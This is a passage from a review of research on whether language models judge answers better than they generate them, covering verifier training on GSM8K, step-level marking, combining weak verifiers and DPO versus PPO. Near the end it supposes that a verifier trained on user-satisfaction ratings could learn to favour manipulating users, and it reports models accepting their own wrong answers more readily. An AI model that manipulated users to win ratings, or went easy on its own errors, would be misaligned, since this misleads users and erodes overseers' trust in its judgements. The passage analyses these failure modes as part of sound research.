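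Developers have responded by using AI to review as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of those surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that they then handled themselves. Interviews suggested that one reason was the growing number of pull requests. Using AI this way also adds some judging, as 89% of developers check whether the AI's comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

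## How language models compare at checking and answering

To measure how well language models judge answers, researchers often have one model answer a set of questions and also mark proposed answers to the same questions as right or wrong. This tests claim (b) with a language model in place of the annotator.

### Putting both scores on one scale

A model's accuracy when answering is the share of questions it gets right. Its accuracy when judging is harder to interpret, because a judge that accepts every answer will score well if most of the answers are right. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, had language models answer 905 trivia questions and grade one another's answers. Google's PaLM-2 answered 66% of the questions correctly and graded 70% of the other models' answers correctly. Although its grading score was higher, a grader that marked all of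 those answers correct would have scored about 71%.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It averages the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A fair comparison between checking and answering has to account for the score that guessing would get, as it does when the judge chooses between two outputs.

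Subtracting 50 points is not quite enough, because a perfect judge then scores 50 while a perfect answerer scores 100. A better benchmark is a model that judges correctly when it knows the answer and tosses a coin when it doesn't. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its balanced accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

A model that answers 40% of questions correctly should reach 70% as a judge without any special ability to judge. Only a score above 70% is evidence that judging is easier for it than answering.

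Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, instead measure how much a model's judgements improve its own answers. The model answers each question 128 times, judges every answer, and discards those it rates poorly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the model accepts a share $a$ of the right ones and rejects a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then

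$$\text{gap} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-b)} - p$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, filtering raises accuracy from 30% to 49%, or from 90% to 95%. The same judge produces a gap of 19 points in the first case and 5 in the second, because a model that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. The relative gap is 27% in the first case and 53% in the second.

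The gap is positive whenever $a + b$ exceeds 1, that is, when balanced accuracy is above 50%. A positive gap therefore shows that a model judges its own answers better than chance, but not that it judges better than it answers. Under nearly every method of judging, Song and colleagues found no positive gap in the smallest models they tested on mathematics. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, provided the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score.

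### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, divide generation-verification gaps into three kinds. A factual gap is the difference between recognising that Paris is the capital of France and recalling it. A computational gap, the kind in claim (a), is the difference between checking a solution and finding one. An aesthetic gap is the difference between seeing that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant and writing prose like it. They study factual gaps because a researcher can control which sentences teach a model a fact.

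The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, so that none would be in any model's earlier training data. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models on them, a small and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training text contained no questions. After each pass through the text, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

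All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, a model could verify facts well above chance but recall almost none of them. The gap usually closed with further training, but it never closed for the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have seen the gap open or close.

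The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences drawn from Wikipedia facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to recall the invented facts, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models.

In the last phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

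This suggests that the models were partly recognising pairs of names they had read together. The tests with false statements don't rule that out, because those statements paired an invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria. A model can reject that pairing using information about malaria, even if it can't tell the right invented cure from another invented one.

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. They expected the web to cover the share index most and the lottery least. The models could often neither recall nor verify the oldest and least covered facts. With more coverage they could verify the facts but not reliably recall them, and with the most coverage they could do both. The table gives their averages over the three kinds of fact,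 alongside a benchmark for a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know.

| Model | Correct answers | Balanced accuracy when judging | Expected from knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

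GPT 5.4 scores 28 points higher at judging than at answering, but guessing would account for nearly all of that gap. On average, none of these models is clearly better at judging than its answering score would predict.

The averages hide real gaps on some facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% it would get by relying on the scores it could recall and guessing on the rest. If asked separately about a true and a false score for the same game, it would accept only the true one 70% of the time and only the false one 2% of the time, assuming the two verdicts are independent. Otherwise it would accept both or neither. Partial memory may explain the advantage, since a model that remembers only who won can reject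 some false scores.

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between checking and answering on factual questions. On a set of trivia questions, filtering raised the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one point, even though the largest model answered only 41% correctly. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen these facts often enough to recall them as well as they recognise them, but that explanation doesn't fit well with a model that gets most of the answers wrong. The difference in method may matter more. Davidson and colleagues show the model the right answer and ask whether it is right, whereas filtering can only choose among answers the model has already produced, so being able to recognise the right answer doesn't help if none of them is right.

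### Checking mathematics step by step

A judge can check much more in a proof than in a basketball score. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it was mistaken, insufficiently justified or built on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% of the steps correct.

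Of the 29 verifiers tested, GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.3%. The weaker verifiers failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better verifiers.

Pandit and colleagues then had the three generators check their own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model had written correctly (the solve rate) with the share it judged correctly (the verification rate). The verification rate was usually higher, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving.

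That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a judge that accepts every step has a verification rate equal to the solve rate. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Suppose 58% of the steps are right, and the judge accepts 90% of those but rejects only 30% of the wrong ones. Its verification rate is 65%, seven points above the solve rate, although it misses most of the errors.

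Giving the verifier more time to reason helped with these proofs, which a model can check line by line. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, the harmonic mean of the two rates in balanced accuracy rose from 61% at low reasoning effort to 75% at high effort. Reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned, such as a lottery number. For factual statements, Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning left recall unchanged and sometimes made the judge more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance of true statements rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%.

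Even simple checks can be too hard for a language model. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four sudoku puzzles, where a valid solution has no repeated number in any row, column or block. Filtering answers raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%, but the smaller ones gained essentially nothing. The same models filtered answers to school mathematics more successfully, although the computational gap between solving and checking is probably smaller there.

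### Hard problems and strong generators

How well a model judges an answer also depends on which model wrote it and how hard the question was. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. The verifiers received a worked solution and judged whether its final answer was right.

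The verifiers accepted right answers more often when the problem was easy, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, 39% of their rejections of right answers involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A model that checks this way has to repeat the generator's work, so it gains little from checking being easier in principle.

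Mistakes by stronger generators were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones could make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Human labellers have a similar problem, since they agreed less with researchers when both summaries they were comparing came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

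Using a stronger verifier only partly solves the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers' balanced accuracy rose steadily with their ability to solve problems, but on hard mathematics it levelled off at around 65%. Filtering helped weak to middling generators most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

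Models are also lenient with their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a test in which six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told who had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

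### Combining weak verifiers

One response is to use several other models as judges. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times. Their method, Weaver, then chose one answer by combining the verdicts of 33 reward models and language models. Confusingly, they define the generation-verification gap as the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 100, minus the share where the verifier picks a right one, so a large gap means poor judging.

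Across four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the first answer was right 68% of the time and the most common answer 72% of the time. Weaver's choice was right 88% of the time, close to the 92% a perfect judge would have reached. Choosing by the average score of ten highly ranked reward models gave a right answer only 69% of the time. Much of Weaver's gain therefore came from identifying which verifiers were reliable.

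Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose, for simplicity, that half the answers are right and that each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, and their errors are independent, then the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. This calculation needs no labels, but Weaver does use labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers are right.

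As with human annotators, the calculation is wrong if the verifiers make the same mistakes. The small number of labels also understates the cost, because developers had already trained the reward models on their own labels. Weaver shows that existing verifiers together hold more usable information than any one of them does, but it provides little evidence about how much a new verifier would cost to train.

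### When models produced better than they judged

Some early results suggested that checking might not be easier than answering for language models. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models can produce expert-level work without the understanding a human expert would need. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of these, at least one model was better than people at writing an answer but worse than people at picking the right answer from a list.

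The models trailed humans at choosing but not at writing, which doesn't mean they scored lower at choosing than at writing. Their choices were fragile, though. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it succeeded every time if the alternatives were plainly off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong.

Oh and colleagues compared how accurately each model answered questions with how accurately it graded answers. GPT-4 answered 88% of the trivia questions correctly and graded 80% of the other models' answers correctly. Most of the gap came from grading the answers of Vicuna-13B, a weak model that often added new questions of its own. GPT-4 graded the other two models' answers about as accurately as it answered the questions itself. It also failed to mark about 8% of its own correct answers as correct, so some of its grading errors were on questions it could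 answer.

*GuessBench* (2025) tests models on structures that players built in Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an acceptable picture of a named object 80% of the time, but could name the object in a player's build only 40% of the time. As with semiprimes, the model could choose an easy case when producing, such as a simple castle, but when judging it had to identify whatever the player had built.

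The later studies don't settle whether models are generally better at judging or at producing. Davidson and colleagues note that the paradox concerns different tasks from theirs, and they leave open why the gaps sometimes go in opposite directions. The choice of wrong answers is probably part of the reason. A judge can do well against obvious mistakes and badly against subtle ones, as the results with GPT-4's summaries and the errors of strong generators show. The mistakes a benchmark includes can therefore change the size of the gap, or even its direction.

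### How much training the judge needed

Testing a finished model can't show whether learning to judge takes fewer labels than learning to produce, as claim (c) says, because the test doesn't measure how many examples the model was trained on. Suppose a model needed 100,000 marked solutions to judge answers with a balanced accuracy of 85%, but only 10,000 worked solutions to answer 60% of questions correctly. Its 85% is above the 80% expected from knowing or guessing, so judging would appear easier than answering, even though learning to judge took ten times as many examples.

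Song and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their sudoku result. Most models' pretraining data probably includes many examples of people checking mathematics, but few of people checking sudoku grids. If so, a model's skill at checking mathematics comes partly from those examples, and the tests don't show how much of it does.

The experiment with invented facts comes closer to a fair comparison, because each model learned both to recall and to verify from the same sentences. But Davidson and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions and answer questions, so their experiment controls how often a model has read a fact, but not how much training it needed to turn that reading into reliable verdicts. It also used no labelled judgements, so it can't show how many a reward model would need.

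Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did vary the training. They took three Qwen2.5 models and trained one copy of each only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions, for 1,000 steps each. They then had every copy judge solutions written by a different model:

| Model size | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
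|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The copies trained to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve, with average accuracies within 1.5 points at every model size. In the two smaller models, training to solve improved judging little or not at all, so their skill as judges depended on training to judge, which a test of the finished model would not have taken into account.

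## Experiments that train a verifier and a solver on the same solved problems

The same solved mathematics problems can train either a solver or a verifier, so experiments can compare the two while holding the human labels fixed. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 problems with a worked solution to each. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a solver to reproduce those solutions. To train a verifier, the solver first attempts each problem 100 times, and a short program compares each final answer with the teacher's. This yields 100,000 solutions marked right or wrong, which become the verifier's training data. The verifier can then choose among several attempts at a new problem or supply the reward for further training.

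The teacher does the same work either way. The marks add no human information, since the program computes them from answers already in the written solutions. But the two routes use very different amounts of computation.

### School mathematics with GPT-3

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave the first clear result of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They commissioned the GSM8K dataset for OpenAI. It contains 8,500 school math problems that each take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They used about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing.

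For the SFT route, the researchers trained GPT-3 models on the written solutions for 20 passes and allowed one attempt at each test problem. For the verifier route, they trained a generator on the same solutions for only two passes, because further training made its attempts too similar. They then sampled 100 attempts at each training problem and trained a copy of the generator to predict which were right. On each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions from the generator and took the one the verifier scored highest as the answer.

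After SFT alone, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems. With a verifier of the same size, it solved slightly more than an SFT model with 175 billion parameters, so adding the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. OpenAI reported that the best system solved 55%, nearly twice the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-3. It also gave some of the problems to a small sample of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that SFT alone would need at least 100 times as many training problems to bring the largest model to 80%.

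With few training problems, the verifier gave no benefit over SFT. It outperformed SFT only as the training set grew, and the 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer problems to do so than the 6-billion-parameter one. This counts against the explanation that verifiers simply take fewer examples to learn, since their lead should then have been largest when problems were scarce.

Cobbe and colleagues think that verifiers trained on few problems memorise the answers. For example, 500 problems would yield 50,000 marked attempts but only 500 different right answers. A network that memorises those answers can mark every attempt without using the reasoning, but this doesn't help it on new problems. The number of distinct problems therefore matters more than the number of marks. Having the verifier predict success after every token, instead of only at the end, reduced the overfitting, as did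 dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution rather than a thorough check. This fits the idea that a useful verifier can be simpler than a good solver, but coarse signs can mislead. The 6-billion-parameter system improved as the number of attempts per problem rose to 400 and then got worse, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

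### How much comes from extra attempts

The comparison with the larger model does not control for computation. Running a model takes computation roughly proportional to its parameters times the tokens it processes. Writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter generator and scoring them with a verifier of the same size therefore takes about as much computation as writing one solution with a 1,200-billion-parameter model, or around seven times as much as writing one with the 175-billion-parameter model.

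An SFT model can also make 100 attempts without a verifier and give the most common answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes this comparison for a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on GSM8K. The table shows the share of test problems the model got wrong. The last column weights each attempt's vote by the verifier's score.

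| Training | One answer | Most common of 96 answers | Vote weighted by a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| SFT, then training on attempts with the right answer | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| SFT, then training on attempts the verifier prefers | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |

Voting over 96 attempts from the SFT model removed 18.8 points of error, and the verifier removed another 7.5, so about 70% of the improvement needed no verifier. Cobbe and colleagues compared their verifier with a single SFT answer, so their result probably overstates what the verifier contributed.

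The "one answer" column is a fairer test of whether a verifier helps to train a better generator, because every model uses about the same computation on a new problem. In the second row, the generator attempted each training problem 96 times, and the researchers trained it further on a randomly chosen attempt that reached the right answer. In the third row, they trained it on the attempt that the verifier scored highest. They repeated this for up to five rounds. Both methods used the same written solutions and answers, but the one with the learned verifier had a lower error rate (31.2% against 35.0%).

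This is modest evidence for claim (d), that two-stage training yields a better generator from the same labels. The 3.8-point difference on 1,319 test problems is only about twice the standard error, and the researchers used test error to choose the best round. But the result was similar when they skipped SFT and started from a model prompted with five worked examples. The error rate was then 36.4% after training on right answers and 31.5% after training with the verifier.

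### Marking answers or marking steps

A verifier trained on an answer key can be a better guide than the key itself, partly because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In one example from Uesato and colleagues, a model calculating how many face masks someone uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number, 12.

The verifier seems to have learned to check reasoning. After each step, it predicted whether the solution would end with the right answer. Its predictions matched that outcome for 77% of steps, but for 85% they matched human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for the network than working out the final answer internally. Claim (c) holds only if training favours good verifiers in this way. The researchers caution that the effect may be specific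 to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

They also tested how much the written solutions helped. One model learned from full solutions, which run to hundreds of tokens each. Another started from five worked examples and otherwise learned only from final answers, which are one to four tokens long. With voting, the first model got 22.3% of the answers wrong and the second got 23.5% wrong. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, annotators found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. Supplying only final answers saves less labour than the token counts suggest, because the labeller still has to solve each problem.

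Annotators also read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. A verifier that also learned from these marks reduced the final-answer error only from 14.8% to 14.1%, and the share of right answers with a wrong step from 4.4% to 3.5%. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later reported a clearer advantage. It found the reward model trained on step marks much more reliable, but left open whether this holds outside mathematics.

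Training on right-or-wrong marks, unlike training on comparisons, also lets a verifier estimate the probability that a solution is correct. A developer can then set a threshold and have the system decline to answer when the estimate falls below it. When Uesato and colleagues let their system skip the 30% of problems with the lowest estimates, the error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

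### Later scores on the same test

Models have long since surpassed these results. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 solved 63.2% of GSM8K problems with one agent and 91.3% with 25. OpenAI's o3 was accurate enough that *KisMATH* (2025) could use its disagreements with the answer key to find 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 test problems.

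Some models may score higher on GSM8K partly because their training data included its test problems. *Excess Separability* (2026) discusses GSM1k, a newly written set of problems matched to GSM8K in difficulty. Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8 points lower for some model families, but frontier models showed little or no drop. The experiments from 2021 and 2022 measured how much a verifier helped generators that often failed. A verifier can add little on GSM8K when the generator already solves nearly every problem.

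### Why imitation may learn more slowly

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect verifiers to do better. It compares a learner that is given $n$ correct solutions by an expert with one that is given marks on $n$ of the model's own solutions. Each solution may use up to $H$ tokens and scores one point for each token left when it reaches the right answer, so with $H = 100$, a solution that gets there after 40 tokens scores about 60.

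The expert's solutions are all correct, but some are quick and others wander. A learner that only imitates them has no marks to show which kind to prefer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two learners fall short of a good expert's average score by

$$\text{at least } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{for imitation,} \qquad \text{at most } \frac{H}{n} \quad \text{with a verifier}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the scores of solutions to the same problem vary. In the worst case it is of order $H$, which makes the bound for imitation $H/\sqrt{n}$. With $H = 100$, the two rates give:

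| Labels ($n$) | Imitation, $H/\sqrt{n}$ | Verifier, $H/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.01 points |

By these rates, 100 marks are as good as 10,000 written solutions. The verifier's shortfall is 10 times smaller than the solver's with 100 labels and 100 times smaller with 10,000. The difference in points still shrinks, from 9 to about 1, because both learners are improving. The difference grows only if solutions get longer as labels are added. For example, when $n$ equals $H$, the solver's shortfall is $\sqrt{H}$ and the verifier's is 1.

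The slow rate for imitation agrees with Joshi and colleagues' bound for imperfect demonstrations, since a correct solution that wastes tokens counts as imperfect under this scoring.

The result depends on two conditions. First, solutions to the same problem must vary enough. If $\sigma$ is only 1, the bound for imitation at $n = 100$ is 0.1 points, below the verifier's bound of 1, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to prefer the verifier. Second, the model must have a reasonable chance of writing solutions somewhat better than its own average, a condition called anti-concentration. If only one solution in a million is right, 100 marks will almost certainly all be "wrong", and the verifier will have nothing to learn from.

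In Setlur and colleagues' theorem, the advantage comes from having marks that distinguish better solutions from worse ones, and the imitator is not given those marks. The theorem does not assume that learning to verify is easier than learning to generate, so it supports (d) without relying on (c).

### Testing the condition about varied solutions

Setlur and colleagues tested the prediction on MATH, a harder set of problems than GSM8K, using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They controlled how varied the base model's solutions were, and imitation did poorly when the solutions were more varied, as the theorem predicts. The verifier's lead also grew when both methods could use more tokens on each problem. The common pretrained models they examined met both of the theorem's conditions.

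Best-of-n with a verifier also did better than S1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate long reasoning traces, at a range of token budgets. Because this comparison limits the tokens each method may use, it largely avoids the objection that best-of-n did better by making more attempts.

These experiments are weaker evidence about solutions written by people. The Llama models in the SFT arm learned from traces that the researchers had stitched together from model samples. Such traces may be more varied than a teacher's worked solutions, or worse to imitate for other reasons. Solutions from a teacher who always writes in the same concise style would vary little, and Setlur and colleagues expect SFT to work well in that case.

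*Learn from What We HAVE*, a robotics paper, offers some support outside mathematics. It applies Setlur and colleagues' reasoning to objects that look alike but open in different ways, such as a door that might need a push or a pull. In simulation, a generator that used the robot's earlier attempts failed to open 20% of objects. A generator that ignored those attempts, paired with a verifier that used them, failed on 2%. The simulator supplied the correct actions and the scores, so here too no human had to provide the labels.

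### Answer keys and human judgement

Once someone has solved the problems, marking new solutions against an answer key takes almost no further human work. Cobbe and colleagues' procedure produces about 750,000 marked solutions from 7,500 problems. If a person spent two minutes judging each one, the marking would take 25,000 hours. Training a verifier on human marks would therefore require a far larger labelling budget than SFT, or the verifier would have to be trained on far fewer marks. Researchers can also reuse the key to mark new solutions whenever the generator changes, whereas annotators would have to start again.

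Marking by final answer is consistent but imperfect. It accepts solutions that are right by luck and can reject right answers in an unexpected form. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes current marking rules, which compare numbers for GSM8K and tidied-up formulas for MATH, and notes that the MATH rule fails to match some equivalent expressions. A rule like this might reject $1/\sqrt{2}$ when the key has $\sqrt{2}/2$. These errors differ in kind from the disagreements between people who compare summaries.

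Marking by results may also work worse when bad behaviour can produce good results. In mathematics, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so training a verifier on answers rewards it for detecting wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with a system that users rate for satisfaction, where manipulating the users may raise the ratings. A verifier trained on those ratings could learn to favour manipulation. Many tasks, such as summarising a Reddit post, also have no answer key, so developers have to pay for every label, usually a comparison between two outputs.

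## Experiments that give the same comparisons to a reward model and to direct training

The most direct test of claim (d), that two-stage training yields a better generator from the same labels, is to train two copies of the same model on the same comparisons, one with two-stage training and the other with DPO.

The first results favoured DPO. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the 2023 paper that introduced DPO found that it matched or beat two-stage training at summarising and at controlling the sentiment of a text. The two-stage training used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the generator in small steps. By early 2024 the evidence looked contradictory. Xu, Fu and colleagues pointed out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that many of the best academic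 benchmark results came from DPO, but the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used reward models and PPO.

### Comparisons from 2024

Xu and colleagues found that PPO worked much better with large batches, a rescaled learning signal, and a reference model that slowly follows the generator. With these settings, PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming contests, with generators of up to 34 billion parameters.

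They also identified a weakness in DPO. Suppose there are three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference model writes A half the time, B half the time and C never, and the only comparison favours A over B. If the trained generator gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, DPO's loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero. A generator that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly, although nobody has judged C. PPO can't produce this generator, because the KL penalty for writing C is infinite.

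Real language models never give an output a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty is finite in practice. But the problem also appeared in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight outputs, where DPO raised the probability of one unjudged output from 0.11 to 0.23. On real comparisons, DPO did better when the outputs in the dataset resembled those of the generator being trained.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, noted that earlier comparisons had relied on ground-truth rewards or small synthetic tasks. They used five ordinary datasets instead. With each one, they trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, once with DPO and once with PPO against a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. They used at most 60,908 comparisons per dataset. The scores are averages over six kinds of skill, which 11 benchmarks measured:

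| Source of the comparisons | DPO | Reward model and PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Human annotators (HH-RLHF) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Language model rankings (Nectar) | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| Language model ratings (UltraFeedback) | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO is statistically significant, but the choice of comparisons mattered much more, changing DPO's score by up to 6.3 points. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. On the Chatbot Arena comparisons, PPO's whole advantage came from safety, where it lowered the SFT model's score from 91.8 to 79.4, while DPO lowered it to 67.3.

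A reward model can also use prompts that nobody has labelled, because it can score the generator's replies, whereas DPO needs a comparison for every prompt. When Ivison and colleagues trained the generator on school mathematics problems against a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the generator's accuracy on new problems rose from 46% to 62%. The benefit was limited to mathematics. Adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture slightly lowered the average score, from 62.8 to 62.4.

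PPO and DPO differ both in their algorithm and in the outputs they train on, so these results don't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, a relative of DPO's called IPO, for both offline and online training. Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, while online training uses new pairs that the generator writes as it learns. A preference model labelled the new pairs after learning from the same comparisons that offline training used.

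A larger model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human annotators, relabelling the original comparisons and later judging the trained generators. Tang and colleagues then compared generators at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. Its lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. The search for good settings was wider for offline training, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

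To find the cause, they saved every labelled pair from an online run. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat task. Since the pairs were the same, it seems to matter that each one comes from roughly the current version of the generator. Light shuffling, which keeps this mostly true, did no harm.

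Tang and colleagues also trained the SFT model offline on pairs written by the final online generator. That generator was very good, but the SFT model improved only slightly. Datasets worked better if at least one output in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts. Increasing the generator from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly.

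The experiment also showed that a network's accuracy at judging outputs can be a poor guide to the quality of those it produces. The offline generators judged the original pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy and the online ones with less than 50%, yet the online ones wrote better outputs. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with output quality. A generator can learn to rank a pair correctly while making both outputs less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls more, and offline training often had this effect. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that a fall in DPO's loss does not guarantee any particular increase in expected reward.

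*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also found an advantage for on-policy samples. Methods that actively lower the probability of bad outputs did well too. According to Tang and colleagues, the paper found no clear gain from on-policy samples in some cases, such as when the highest-reward outputs were already within the range of the dataset.

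### The same model, comparisons and optimiser

Swamy and colleagues ran an even more tightly controlled comparison, on the Reddit summarisation task that Stiennon and colleagues had used. They took three open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on about 117,000 summaries. They then trained one copy of each SFT model on 92,900 human comparisons using offline DPO. To another copy they added one layer that outputs a score, and they trained it as a reward model on the same comparisons.

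For two-stage training, the generator produced 25 summaries for each prompt and the reward model ranked them. DPO then trained the generator on pairs made of the top and bottom summaries for each prompt. This "online DPO" collected all its samples in one batch at the start, not continuously during training. It used the same settings and number of training steps as offline DPO, so only the pairs differed. The reward model scored up to 2.3 million summaries, but people supplied no further labels.

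GPT-4o then judged summaries of 600 posts. When both methods started from the SFT model, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. With 600 posts, the standard error of a win rate is about two points, so a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The gap stayed roughly constant when Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. They had also tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results.

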